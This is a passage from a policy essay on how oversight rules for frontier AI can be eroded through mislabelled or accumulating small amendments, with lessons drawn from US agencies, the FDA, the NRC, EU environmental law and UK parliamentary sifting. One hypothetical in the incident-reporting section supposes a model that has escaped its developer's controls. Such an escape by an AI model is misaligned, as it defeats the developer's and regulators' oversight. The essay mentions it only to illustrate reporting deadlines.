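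The 30 days start when the developer modifies its framework, so the public learns of the change afterwards, as with an interim final rule, and has no right to comment. A developer could change its framework on 1 March, release a model under the new terms on 10 March and publish those terms on 31 March. It would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments under the framework when it released the model, but readers would not yet have seen the version of the framework that governed those assessments.

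Developers also decide whether a new version of an existing model is "substantially modified," in which case they must publish a new transparency report when they release it. The law requires a company's public framework to explain how it makes that decision. But a company could still avoid a new report by extending a model's training and classifying the result as a minor update.

OpenAI's revision of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law, shows how these terms might apply. OpenAI said the new version focused more sharply on the most serious risks and gave its staff clearer guidance, but two of the changes were harder to classify.

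OpenAI removed persuasion from the main risk categories tracked in its safety framework. This is the risk that a model could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale. OpenAI said it would handle the problem in other ways, such as investigating misuse and restricting the use of its products for political campaigning. "Sharper focus" is a fair label for this change, though the framework now covers less. Under SB 53, OpenAI could probably argue that the change was not material, because the statute defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk and does not list persuasion among the dangers.

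In the new version, OpenAI also said that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It reasoned that holding back may achieve little once an equally dangerous system is available elsewhere. Before doing so, it promised to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

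This clause did not alter any safeguard when OpenAI published it, but it is the more important change because it affects how later changes would be classified. If OpenAI used the clause to relax a safeguard, it could say that it was applying the framework, not modifying it, and that the 30-day rule therefore did not apply. Its promise to acknowledge an adjustment would partly make up for this, but OpenAI can revise that promise too, since it is part of the framework. A regulator would have good grounds for treating the addition of such a clause as a material change from the start.

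There is a reasonable case for leaving the first decision to the developer. Frameworks contain job titles and descriptions of tests that go out of date within months, and requiring a formal justification for every edit would make the important changes harder to find. Companies might also respond to heavy scrutiny by making vaguer promises that they would never need to modify. The law already gives them some reason to be careful, because a company that quietly changes its practice but leaves the old framework online risks a penalty for failing to comply with it.

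However, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to have these duties. The attorney general would also have to find out about an unpublished change, most likely from an employee. Neither law sets a standard for the justification, so one sentence about competition would seem to meet the requirement, and the weaker framework would remain in force.

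### Whether the state laws will survive

Congress could pre-empt all these state duties, meaning it could pass a federal law that overrides them and stops states from enforcing them. It has not done so, and as of 26 October 2026 there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. Both states' laws therefore still stand.

The White House has tried to pressure the states without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard. It also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws the department considered onerous. By June 2026 that effort had stalled in the courts, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*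 reports. The label "onerous" could also weaken AI rules, because it would give a state that wanted its broadband money a reason to weaken its own law. The department would never have to propose or defend an AI rule.

In March the White House urged Congress to replace the state laws with uniform federal rules, but Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) warned that the effort could fail for lack of consensus. The most promising attempt was a June draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), which also quotes a safety group's complaint that the bill does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

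A single national law could be better than two similar state laws, particularly if it gave a federal agency the staff and access to check developers' claims. But if it imposed weaker duties than California's law, even a temporary override would have lasting effects, because several generations of models could appear in three years. At the end of November, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has contested every federal pre-emption move since the executive order, was still arguing that no president or agency can erase a state's AI law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

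## How small changes add up

Everyone affected would notice if a federal law overrode California's, but a series of small amendments could weaken the same duties just as much without any one of them attracting attention. The usual triggers for extra scrutiny, such as the tests for a major US rule and for an EU impact assessment, depend on the size of a single change. The effects of earlier amendments normally don't count towards either test, so a series of small cuts can stay below the threshold whether or not anyone planned it.

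### The arithmetic

Take an invented law that covers 200 AI models, under which any amendment that removes at least 10 percent of the covered models needs a full review. An amendment that removes 5 percent takes effect without review and leaves 190 models. The next removes 5 percent of those, and so on. After ten amendments:

**coverage left = 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60**

The law now covers about 120 models. It has lost 40 percent of its coverage, four times the loss that triggers a review, but nobody has reviewed any part of that loss.

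Officials make a mistake when they compare each amendment with the text just before it, which earlier amendments have already weakened. If they compared each new version with the original, the third amendment would trigger a review, because three successive reductions of 5 percent produce a total loss of about 14 percent (0.95^3 ≈ 0.86).

The effects of cuts to different parts of a law multiply in the same way. A regulator can make a developer fix a dangerous flaw only if the law covers the model, the testing is deep enough to find the flaw, the developer reports it, and the regulator acts. If four amendments each reduce a different one of these to 90 percent of its former level, the combined result is 0.9^4, or about 66 percent. A law that once led to the correction of 30 dangerous flaws in every 100 would now lead to the correction of about 20. An official who reviewed only one of the amendments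 would correctly report a loss of a tenth.

The multiplication assumes that the losses are independent, and they may not be. If one amendment exempts small developers and another excuses them from reporting, the second removes nothing further, so the total loss is smaller than calculated. The loss could also be larger, because the exempted tenth of models might include the most dangerous ones, and because developers who test less will find fewer problems to report.

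The calculation also needs a measurable starting level. Officials could count the covered models if developers disclosed enough about them, but there is no agreed unit for the depth of testing. The figure of "90 percent" of the former testing is therefore a way to reason about the problem, not something a regulator could measure.

Both examples assume that every amendment loosens the law. If five of the ten amendments each cut coverage by 5 percent and the other five each raised it by 5 percent, nearly 99 percent of the original coverage would remain. Whether small changes erode a law therefore depends on whether most of them loosen it.

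### What happened to 183 rules

The best evidence comes from *Dynamic Rulemaking*, a 2017 study in which Wagner, West and colleagues traced what American agencies did to their rules after finalising them. They took four complete programmes at three agencies, going back to the mid-1970s, and searched for every later final rule that changed an original, or "parent", rule. Law students recorded the label, length and procedure of each revision, and the agency's stated reason for it. The researchers also wrote detailed histories of a lightly, a moderately and a heavily revised rule from each programme.

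They found 462 revisions to 183 parent rules, or about 2.5 for each. Agencies had revised 73 percent of the parent rules at least once. (The study's counts for the separate programmes add up to 573 revisions, so the total is uncertain, but revision was common on either figure.)

| Programme | Parent rules revised at least once | Use of notice and comment for revisions | Direction of the changes, in a preliminary count |
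|---|---|---|---|
| EPA rules requiring companies to test chemicals | 21 of 21 | Rare | A high share looser or later |
| EPA limits on toxic air pollution | 67 of 81 | More often than in the other programmes | Not reported |
| OSHA workplace safety standards | 22 of 40 | About a third | Most looser or later |
| FCC broadcasting rules | 23 of 41 | 38 percent | Mostly unclear, the rest fairly evenly split |

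Overall, agencies used notice and comment for a third of the revisions, compared with about half of all federal rules. Outsiders had a say in another quarter of the revisions by other means, such as filing a petition or objecting to a direct final rule. Some of the gap is no cause for concern, because revisions are more likely than new rules to be trivial. For example, OSHA once issued a correction to change "of" to "or" in a table.

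Who took part varied widely between agencies. Broadcasters with opposing interests watched the FCC closely and often petitioned it. Both unions and employers monitored OSHA's standards. But when a manufacturer wanted to change a chemical test, it usually negotiated with EPA in private, and EPA published the result later, sometimes after the company had already run the test. Many of EPA's notices of these changes contained only the new wording. One listed a new gas, flow rate and treatment time without giving the old requirements or a reason for changing them.

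EPA's rule on testing a group of chemicals called fluoroalkenes comes closest to the invented law above. EPA revised it five times in six years without notice and comment. Each revision looked minor, but Wagner and colleagues judged the combined effect significant. This rule was revised more heavily than is typical, but deadline extensions were common. Three-quarters of the revisions to chemical-testing rules extended a deadline, usually by about a year, and in some cases the extensions added up to five or six years.

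OSHA did something similar with a duty to warn workers about formaldehyde, which causes cancer. It suspended the duty seven or eight times over three years (the study gives both figures) while it argued with the White House about paperwork. A worker who read any one of these notices would have expected to wait a few months.

### Does revision mean erosion?

In a pilot count that the researchers had not yet checked for quality, most changes at OSHA and in EPA's chemical-testing programme appeared to reduce or delay requirements, as the erosion argument predicts. The FCC's changes in the same count did not follow this pattern.

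Small revisions can also tighten rules. OSHA once replaced "should" with "shall" in a standard for a risky method of lifting concrete floors into place, which made a recommendation mandatory. The agency said it was correcting a technical error and did not take public comments. After notice and comment, EPA removed wording that had accidentally exempted some leaks of hydrochloric acid from all federal regulation.

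A looser rule isn't always worse. A laboratory may discover that a required test doesn't work, and an agency can start with a stricter rule if it can easily correct its mistakes. For this reason, Wagner and colleagues doubt that counting changes that loosen or tighten rules can separate good revisions from bad ones.

The study therefore suggests that revisions tend to loosen a rule when regulated companies are the only outsiders following them closely, but it doesn't support the claim that revision in itself weakens rules. Four programmes are too few to prove this pattern, though the explanation is plausible. Revisions to frontier AI rules may or may not follow it. Many campaigners, journalists and rival companies would notice a proposal to change a compute threshold, much as broadcasters noticed changes at the FCC. Far fewer would notice a change in how long testers must spend looking for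 a dangerous capability, as with the chemical-testing rules.

### Splitting a project to avoid assessment

European environmental law has dealt with this problem for decades, because property developers can gain by dividing a large project into small ones. A 1985 directive requires an assessment of projects likely to have significant environmental effects. For some types of project, governments can set thresholds to decide which ones need assessing. Ireland set them by area: 50 hectares for peat extraction, 70 for new forests and 100 for land reclamation.

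In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice held that these thresholds were unlawful. A government that sets a threshold by size must also ensure that developers cannot get around the directive by splitting projects. The Commission's examples included the Burren, a limestone landscape full of archaeological remains. A survey there had found 59 sites where landowners had recently bulldozed rock and cleared scrub to make pasture. The sites averaged just over four hectares, none came near the threshold, and none had been assessed. Ireland replied that they covered only about 250 of the Burren's 30,000 hectares. It did not dispute that no peat project in the country had ever been assessed.

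Ireland also argued that the Commission had not proved any actual abuse of the thresholds. The Court answered that the Commission didn't have to, because the gap was visible in the wording of the law and the directive was meant to prevent damage. By the same reasoning, legislators can close a gap in an AI rule's review trigger without waiting for a series of amendments to do harm.

Ireland already had a running total for forestry. It added together adjacent land planted by or for the same applicant over the previous three years. The Court found this inadequate because several developers could plant next to one another, each staying below 70 hectares.

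Ireland lost again in 2008, in another *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland*, partly because it allowed developers to obtain approval after building. According to Agence Europe's *Ireland found guilty of failing to fully transcribe environmental impact assessments directive* (2008), the Court ruled out assessments made after work had begun and required authorities to treat related works as part of the project. Timing matters at least as much for AI rules, because officials who add up a series of postponements only after the last one has taken effect cannot recover the lost time.

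In the 1999 judgment, the Court also held that even a small project can have significant effects in a sensitive place, so a threshold based on area alone is not enough. Similarly, a one-word amendment may have significant effects if it changes a sensitive provision, such as the definition of a covered model, so a trigger should not depend on the size of an amendment alone.

### Changes to a medical device

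The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, has to deal with small product changes that add up. Before selling many kinds of medical device, a manufacturer must show the FDA that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The manufacturer must file again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Manufacturers make small changes all the time, and most of these changes don't need a new filing.

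FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) advises manufacturers to compare each modified device with the version the FDA last cleared, even if they have changed it several times since. If a company shortened a device's battery life by 4 percent in each of five updates, it would have to assess the fifth update by the total loss of about 18 percent. Once the cumulative effect crosses the threshold, the company should submit a new 510(k). Until then, it must keep a record of each change. Manufacturers should assess changes made at the same time both separately and together.

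A new filing should also describe earlier changes that the company made without filing, if the original filing would have covered the features that changed. For example, it should mention a reworded safety warning but usually not a different resistor on a circuit board. Reviewers can then see how much the device has changed since they last examined it.

This is a better model than the Irish forestry rule because waiting three years doesn't reset the comparison. Its weakness is that the manufacturer decides whether the total is significant. The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers have a legal duty to file, and FDA inspectors can ask for their records. The FDA has separate guidance for software changes, which are more frequent.

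Industry has resisted stricter versions. When the FDA first tried to update its advice in 2011, companies claimed that the draft would enormously increase the number of filings. Congress forced the agency to withdraw it the following year, according to Sidley's *US FDA Issues Final Guidance on Changes Related to Cleared* (2017). A cumulative trigger that produced too many reviews of AI amendments could also be withdrawn.

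### A baseline, a register and a running total

An equivalent for AI rules would start with a fixed baseline, the text as of its last full review. The baseline should include the guidelines, codes and test methods that determine what a duty means in practice. It should change only when another full review approves a new text.

| | Irish forestry rule | FDA device guidance | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
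| What counts towards the total | Adjacent planting by or for one applicant | All changes to one device | All changes to one duty, whoever makes them |
| Starting point | Three years earlier | The version last cleared | The text last fully reviewed |
| What triggers review | More than 70 hectares | A possible significant effect on safety or effectiveness | A set loss in any duty, or a change on a fixed list |
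| How to get around it | Use several developers, or wait | Judge the total to be insignificant | Choose a measure that hides the loss |

A baseline would not prevent erosion. In the invented law, every third cut of 5 percent would trigger a review. If each review approved the cuts and reset the baseline, nine amendments would still reduce coverage to 63 percent, but the public would have had three chances to see the accumulated loss and object.

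The baseline also has to record facts such as how many models the law covers, because coverage can change without an amendment. The Commission ran into this problem in Ireland, where it complained that intensive sheep farming had degraded 60,000 hectares but failed to show that the grazing was a "project". A trigger based only on amendments would likewise miss a threshold that became outdated because developers had learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

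The second component is a public register of changes. Wagner and colleagues had to search legal databases to reconstruct the history of many rules because the government's tracking was incomplete. They recommend that agencies keep such records as standard practice. A useful entry would show the old and new wording side by side, the label the official chose, and the effect on each duty compared with the baseline. A list of dates is not enough. EPA kept unusually complete lists of the revisions to its chemical-testing rules, but it explained those revisions less well than the other agencies explained theirs.

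The register should also include changes that need no amendment, such as a looser reporting schedule that New York's oversight office grants to one developer. An entry could show the schedule without revealing what the reports contain.

Officials should keep one running total of changes for each duty, whichever body makes them, or they could repeat the mistake in Ireland's forestry rule. In Europe, for example, the Commission might shorten the list of test results that developers must document, and a standards body might then accept fewer tests. Each change would be modest, but both would weaken the same duty to test.

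Developers deserve the same protection against a series of small additions to the rules. Ten amendments that each raised compliance costs by 5 percent would together raise them by 63 percent, which a small company might not survive. The FDA's trigger covers changes that could significantly improve a device as well as those that could make it worse, and an AI trigger could similarly cover amendments that tighten the rules as well as those that loosen them.

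### Protection is not one number

Combining all the duties into a single protection score, and ordering a review whenever the score fell by 10 percent, would require someone to decide how much weight to give each duty. Suppose a law gives outside testers 20 days with each model and sets a maximum fine of $10 million. Halving the fine might hardly weaken the deterrent for a very rich developer, while halving the testing time could let a dangerous capability go unnoticed. An official who chose the weights could make either cut look small, or offset the lost testing time in the score by requiring a new form.

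Keeping a separate total for each duty would avoid some of these problems. A review could begin when any one total fell by a set amount, or when several fell by smaller amounts together. A gain in one duty would not cancel a loss in another. Comparing each duty with its baseline would already account for reversals. If one amendment cut testing from 20 days to 15 and a later one restored the 20 days, the total loss would be zero.

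Some duties have no natural unit of measurement. For those, officials could list what a developer may lawfully do now that the baseline prohibited, such as releasing a model without outside testing. Officials would not need to weight the items, and an ordinary reader can judge whether the difference matters. Some changes, such as deleting a duty or exempting a whole class of models, could trigger a review regardless of the totals.

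Officials would still have to use judgment, and they could make mistakes or favor their own interests. The register would at least let outsiders repeat the comparison. It would also help distinguish changes that add up to harm from a large number of harmless ones, because even a hundred corrected misprints would add nothing to any total.

Under a cumulative trigger, a regulator might delay a small, sensible amendment because it would set off a review of every change since the baseline. The FDA reduces a similar problem by letting a manufacturer go ahead with minor changes while it waits for clearance of a major one, provided that the minor changes can work without the major one. While a review is pending, a regulator could likewise go ahead with corrections that don't change any duty.

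## Checks on the label: criteria, reasons, objections and independent reviewers

A running total can catch a series of small amendments, but it doesn't stop an official from mislabeling one large amendment. A safeguard against that has to apply when the official chooses the label. Lawmakers can set written criteria for the choice, require the official to publish reasons, let outsiders object, or have an independent reviewer check the label.

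### The questions a nuclear plant must answer

American nuclear plants often change their equipment and procedures, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could not keep up if it had to approve every change first. Under the NRC's regulation 10 CFR 50.59, as published in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), an operator can make a change without approval only if the change leaves the technical specifications in its licence alone and meets none of a list of criteria. Otherwise, the operator must first obtain a licence amendment.

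An older version of the rule asked whether a change involved an "unreviewed safety question", a phrase quoted in an early NRC paper. The NRC rewrote the test in a final rule in the Federal Register (1999). Under the 1999 criteria, an operator needs approval for a change that would more than minimally increase the frequency or consequences of an accident it has already analysed, or the likelihood or consequences of an equipment malfunction. It also needs approval if the change could cause a new type of accident, would alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material, or departs from the method used in the plant's safety analysis.

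The operator answers these questions itself, but inspectors can check its answers. According to NRC inspection guidance (2001), the operator must keep a written evaluation of why each change needed no approval and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. Two years would be too long for frontier AI, because a developer could release several models under the changed rule before anyone saw the summary.

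The NRC has a shorter list of questions for licence amendments themselves, introduced in its *New Procedures for Providing Public Notice Concerning Issuance of Amendments* (1983). The questions, reproduced in FindLaw's *Issuance of amendment*, are whether the amendment would significantly increase the probability or consequences of a known accident, make a new kind of accident possible, or significantly reduce a margin of safety. An agency can sort changes with only these three questions, though what counts as significant is open to argument.

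### A similar list for AI rules

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Suppose a regulator with the power to amend a similar rule wants to replace "discovering" with "confirming" and calls this a clarification. If a developer found signs on 1 March that a model had escaped its controls, it would probably have to report by 16 March under the old wording. If it took six weeks to confirm the escape, it would have until 27 April under the new wording.

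| Nuclear question | Version for an AI rule | Answer for this amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Would a known accident become more likely? | Would any developer have to test, mitigate or report less, or later? | Yes, reports could arrive six weeks later |
| Would its consequences be worse? | Would the regulator have less time or power to limit the harm? | Yes, other developers with the same fault would get a later warning |
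| Would a new type of accident be possible? | Could a developer lawfully do something the old text prohibited? | Yes, it could stay silent while it investigated |
| Would a design limit change? | Would a threshold, deadline or maximum fine change? | No, the figure is still 15 days |
| Would the method of evaluation change? | Would anyone count or measure something differently? | Yes, the 15 days would start from a different event |

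One yes would be enough to require public comment, and for this amendment the answer to four of the five questions is yes. It may still be a good amendment. Developers could argue that many false alarms would hide the real ones, and someone might suggest a compromise, such as a short provisional report within 15 days and a full one later. For a corrected misprint, the answer to all five questions would be no, and the check would take a few minutes.

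The list would have caught several changes that officials presented as minor. EPA described its methane amendments as small changes to dates, but the answer to the first question is yes when dates are moved later. The answer is also yes for the Commission's plan to abolish the public register of exempt AI systems. California's law doesn't define a "material" change to a company's safety framework, and lawmakers could use such a list to define it. OpenAI's clause allowing it to relax safeguards if a rival did so would then count as material from the day OpenAI added it, because it permitted something new.

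Officials would still answer the questions about their own amendments. This is a concern because, in Raso's study, EPA and OSHA seem to have found fewer of their rules significant once that finding meant convening a panel. The questions should be about facts where possible, since it is harder to fudge whether a deadline moves than whether an effect is "significant".

The nuclear rule also has a weakness: an operator compares each change with the plant's safety report "as updated", which includes earlier changes. Several minimal increases could therefore pass separately even if their total is more than minimal. For AI rules, officials should answer the questions by comparing each change with the fixed baseline used for the running total.

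Written criteria don't prevent false claims of urgency, because an agency that calls a rule urgent usually admits that the rule is important. The nuclear questions cover only added risk, so an operator can make a plant safer without asking for approval. AI developers would reasonably want another question about new burdens, since a regulator could otherwise add duties without hearing from them.

### Reasons that outsiders can check

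The public can learn very little from the brief statement of reasons that a US agency must publish when it claims good cause. Squillace interviewed officials at 12 agencies about how they use the exception. An official in the legal office of the bureau that runs export controls said that "everything we do is in the public interest, why else would we do it?" Several agencies said they therefore usually cite a second ground.

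In 1983, ACUS advised agencies to take comments after issuing an urgent rule. In 1995, it recommended direct final rules for nearly all changes on which comment is unnecessary, and interim final rules for urgent changes. Its December 2024 recommendation replaces the conflicting parts of that advice. ACUS now advises agencies to allow at least 30 days for comments on an interim final rule, and in most cases at least 60. People can use that time to contest the claim of urgency as well as the rule.

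The most useful new advice is that the agency should, where appropriate, consult people informally before it chooses a label, to find out whether good cause exists. It can do this through a request for information or a listening session, for example, and should describe the consultation in the published rule.

For example, some new duties under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages banks to meet the credit needs of their communities, were due to begin on 1 April 2024. On 29 March, three federal banking regulators used an interim final rule to postpone them until January 2026. They said the criteria for classifying banks by size would change then, so starting the duties earlier would cause confusion.

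With three days left, public comment was impracticable. The regulators received five comments afterwards, including one from a community coalition that called the delay a "blunt, drastic solution to a minor problem" and wanted a narrower fix. Squillace thinks the regulators should have consulted the affected groups earlier. The regulators had written the underlying rule in 2023, so they probably had time.

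Squillace's strictest proposal is that agencies should not claim good cause for a major rule unless a statute rules out the ordinary procedure, the rule responds to an emergency threatening public health, safety or welfare, or the rule does not affect the rights or benefits of third parties. An agency claiming good cause for a major rule would have to publish a detailed explanation of why comment was unnecessary or could cause substantial harm.

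Squillace overstates the problem in arguing for this, writing that agencies issue 35 percent of major rules as interim final rules. In GAO's 2012 report, 35 percent is the share of major rules issued without a proposal. Only 47 percent of those were interim final rules, or about one major rule in six. The idea is still a good one. It would have required EPA, for example, to explain what harm would come from taking comments on the steel deadlines.

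Many amendments to AI rules would be too small to count as major rules, so for AI the proposal could instead cover any amendment that changes which models the obligations apply to or what their developers must do.

Squillace would also create a separate label, the "no comment final rule", for clerical corrections, technical changes that affect nobody, and changes that a statute dictates. Readers of the Federal Register could then skip those rules. But an agency that misused the label would avoid even the objection period of a direct final rule. Squillace relies on the White House regulatory office and the courts to prevent such misuse.

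Requiring reasons adds little work for an agency, perhaps a few paragraphs for a serious amendment. A requirement to give good reasons would have exposed some of the worst cases, such as the Commission's unexplained email about its sustainability proposal. But ACUS's advice is not binding, and an agency loses nothing by ignoring it. Squillace suggests that the Justice Department could issue its own guidance and refuse to defend agencies that disregard it. This could work because most agencies depend on the department's lawyers in court, but the department answers to the same president as the agencies.

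### Who should be able to object

An objection right lets outsiders challenge an agency's bad reasons. Its usefulness depends partly on whether empty objections can stop harmless changes. In 1995 ACUS told agencies to ask whether a comment raises an issue "serious enough to warrant a substantive response" in an ordinary rulemaking. Under that test, a single objection showing that a change alters a duty would be enough to stop it, but objections that give no reason would not, however many there were.

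The agency could group identical comments and answer each argument once. It could also ask objectors to name the duty that would change and the question on the list that the amendment fails. Anyone who had read the rule could do this quickly, and the requirement would screen out most of the abuse that EPA received in 2017. Even when the bar for objections has been fairly low, they have not made the procedure unworkable. Squillace cites a count by Noah in which agencies withdrew only 59 of 915 direct final rules, about 6 percent, in the three years after ACUS gave its advice.

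People who suspect that an amendment matters but lack the facts to prove it could be given the right to ask the agency a specific question. For example, if a researcher asked which models a new threshold would exclude, the agency would have to answer before the objection period ended, and extend the period if it answered late.

The agency should also have to announce its decision on the objections. Lubbers wanted agencies to normally publish a notice when they receive no significant adverse comment, but ACUS left this optional. Squillace would also have the notice make the rule final for the purposes of court review. With such a notice, the consumer in the baby bath seat case could have sued after learning that the objection had failed. Instead, the consumer missed a deadline that passed before the agency replied.

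Independent evaluators, the outside organisations that test AI models, could have a stronger right to object. They may know from experience what a test would miss if a regulator halved its length. But they depend on developers for access and often for income, so they may hesitate to oppose an amendment that a client wants. They could also object to sensible cuts because compulsory testing brings them work.

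Lawmakers could reduce both problems by keeping objectors' names confidential and requiring objectors to disclose their funding to the regulator. In the EU, the scientific panel could be a better choice, since it can already alert the Commission to dangerous models. An objection from the panel would send an amendment to public consultation, and the Commission could still adopt the amendment afterwards.

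A minority of legislators could hold the right too, but a government can frustrate such a right if it controls the time for debate, as it does in Britain. Ministers there issue many rules as statutory instruments. Most of these follow the negative procedure, in which an instrument becomes law unless either House of Parliament votes to annul it within 40 days. Any member of the House of Commons can propose annulment, but the government decides whether the Commons debates the motion. Blackwell (2018), in *EU (Withdrawal) Act SIs*, found that members proposed 23 such motions in the 2016–17 session and got time to debate ten.

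The record did not improve between December 2019 and March 2023, when members tabled motions against 28 instruments and the Commons debated 11, according to the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament. The leader of the opposition had signed the motions against all but one of those 11. The society's *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system* adds that when a committee holds the debate, it votes on whether it has "considered" the instrument, so members who oppose the instrument have to vote that the committee has not considered it.

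A minority's objection should therefore change the procedure without needing majority support. For example, a fifth of the European Parliament (144 of its 720 members) could be allowed to require a consultation and a published assessment before a new compute threshold took effect. The majority would still decide whether to block the threshold. To stop an opposition party from delaying everything, the law could allow only a few such requests a year and limit each delay to three months. Lawyers might dispute whether the EU treaty permits this, since it mentions only objection and revocation as conditions on delegated powers.

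None of these rights would have stopped EPA's interim final rules before they took effect, because outsiders first saw the rules when they were already binding. Someone has to check a claim of urgency before the rule is published.

### Reviewers inside the government

The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) could do this. It has reviewed proposed regulations since the Reagan administration and can refuse to approve a rule until the agency corrects it. According to Squillace, OIRA usually approves direct final rules quickly because they are minor. One official told him that it also presses agencies to finish their interim final rules, though that official's own agency often takes a long time to do so.

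OIRA works for the president, so it has little reason to insist on public comment when the president wants a rule gone quickly. In 2025, the White House told agencies to repeal supposedly unlawful rules without public comment. Several earlier presidents applied similar pressure by freezing new regulations at the start of their terms, and agencies carrying out a freeze have often relied on good cause, according to the Congressional Research Service.

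Critics also accuse OIRA of delaying health and environmental rules to save companies money. Squillace mentions this criticism as a reason for the Justice Department to write the guidance on good cause. If both criticisms are right, giving OIRA more power over labels could slow stricter AI rules while doing little to stop weaker ones.

When a commissioner exempts a proposal from impact assessment, as in the Ombudsman's three cases, the EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board has no assessment to check. The Commission could let the board decide on exemptions, or at least have it publish an opinion on each one within a few days. If the board decided, the decision would still be made within the Commission, but not by the commissioner who is also responsible for simplification.

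### The British sifting committees

Britain has tried reviewers outside the government. The *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018* gave ministers wide powers to adapt EU law after Brexit. A minister who wanted to use the negative procedure generally had to state in writing that this procedure was appropriate and submit the instrument to a committee in each House. The committees had ten sitting days to recommend the affirmative procedure, under which both Houses must approve an instrument before it becomes law. The minister could reject the recommendation but had to explain why before making the instrument.

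Parliament also wrote some criteria into the Act. For example, instruments that created a criminal offence or a new power to legislate always needed approval, whatever the minister thought.

Blackwell called the system a "toothless sift" because the committees could only advise. The House of Lords had passed an amendment to make their recommendations binding, but the Commons removed it.

| | Commons committee, 2018 to May 2024 | Lords committee, 2018 to March 2026 |
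|---|---|---|
| Accepted the negative procedure | 279 | 303 |
| Asked for the affirmative procedure | 57 | 53 |
| Share for which it asked for more scrutiny | 17% | 15% |

Ministers seem to have accepted every request. The House of Lords reported in 2019 that the government had not rejected any, and UK Parliament's list of refusals, *Ministerial statement of disagreement with sifting recommendation*, has no entries. A reviewer without a veto can therefore change the procedure, at least when refusing requires a public explanation. But ministers gave up little by agreeing, because the affirmative procedure usually meant a 90-minute committee debate and a vote the government could expect to win. They might have refused some requests if an upgrade had threatened a policy they cared about.

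The two committees often disagreed. Between them they asked for more scrutiny of 81 instruments, but both did so for only 29. Even careful reviewers with the same task can reach different conclusions about a label. Letting either committee trigger the stronger procedure caught nearly three times as many instruments as requiring both to agree would have.

Blackwell also warned that ministers could avoid the committees by calling an instrument urgent, and this did happen. After 4 September 2019, with Britain due to leave the EU at the end of October, the government submitted 24 Brexit instruments to Parliament and sent none for sifting. It used the urgent procedure for 12, according to the Hansard Society's *Scrutiny of Statutory Instruments in the spotlight following Supreme Court judgement*. These took effect at once but would lapse unless both Houses approved them within 28 days. A reviewer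 of AI amendments should therefore be able to reject the urgent label too, even with only a day to decide.

For another type of measure, the legislative reform order, a Commons committee can require more scrutiny, not just recommend it. The committee has 30 days to do so, and the minister's choice then stands only if the whole House votes to overrule the committee, as UK Parliament's *Debate on motion to disagree with the procedure recommendation* explains. UK Parliament has no record of such a vote. In 2018 committees in both Houses found that a draft order on the horse-race betting levy did not meet the legal requirements for this procedure, and the order went no further.

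Reviewers also need a text they can realistically examine. One Brexit instrument on product safety ran to more than 600 pages, and the Lords committee responsible said its length and complexity made effective scrutiny difficult. Some impact assessments arrived only after Parliament had debated the instrument. A reviewer of AI rules should receive the evidence with the draft and classify each provision separately. For the EU's AI omnibus, the reviewer could have let the postponed dates go ahead quickly and sent the narrower duty to train staff for a full assessment.

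The work took a lot of legislators' time. Two Lords sub-committees of 11 members each held 49 meetings between October 2018 and April 2019, examining 201 instruments for sifting and another 741 already before Parliament. An AI regulator would produce far fewer amendments, but its reviewers would need more technical help to understand them.

### The cost in time

The obvious objection to these checks is that American rulemaking is already too slow. Squillace, who supports more public comment, agrees that the ordinary procedure can take years and that controversial rules often lead to lawsuits. For example, agencies have repeatedly rewritten the definition of "waters of the United States", which determines what the Clean Water Act covers. The dispute over that definition has reached the Supreme Court four times and is still not settled.

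Seidenfeld doubts that the public benefits much from this delay. He argues that agencies know most of the relevant information before they publish a proposal and that most comments do not change their position. Squillace replies that comments sometimes lead to significant changes, and that agencies read them carefully because a court may later ask how they responded. The Brookings figures partly support both, since EPA accepted many of the knowledgeable comments but very few of the rest.

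A 60-day comment period is about 3 percent of the five years that a typical EPA rule takes. Answering the comments and writing a rule that can survive a lawsuit both take longer. Checks on the label delay most amendments much less than the full procedure would, because only those with the wrong label have to go through it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer takes half a month over each amendment and moves 15 percent of them to a procedure that takes nine months longer:

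**average delay = 0.5 + 0.15 × 9 ≈ 1.9 months**

That would be tolerable for most amendments. But a few wait nine months, which the average doesn't show, and one of those might lower a threshold that was too high to catch dangerous models. A reviewer should be able to let an urgent safety measure take effect while the public comments on it. The Hansard Society proposes a system that would speed up harmless changes as well. A single committee would sort all statutory instruments, and the government could make most of them law as soon as the committee had finished.

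A regulator that found the checks too burdensome might change the meaning of rules through guidance or private letters instead of amending them. The same checks should therefore apply to any document that changes what a developer has to do.

Lawmakers could also make the ordinary procedure for AI rules faster. A regulator could keep an up-to-date list of the models each threshold covers and have experts ready to assess a change, so that it could publish a proposal, take comments for 30 days and answer them, all within three months. A false label would then save the regulator at most three months, and a good amendment sent to the ordinary procedure by mistake would be delayed no longer than that.

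## Limits on the change itself: expiry dates, bans on weakening and court review

Reviewers can misjudge a change's label, and officials can mislead them, so lawmakers can also use safeguards that work even when the label is wrong. They can make urgent changes expire after a set time, ban some changes regardless of their label, and let courts undo the rest.

### Expiry dates

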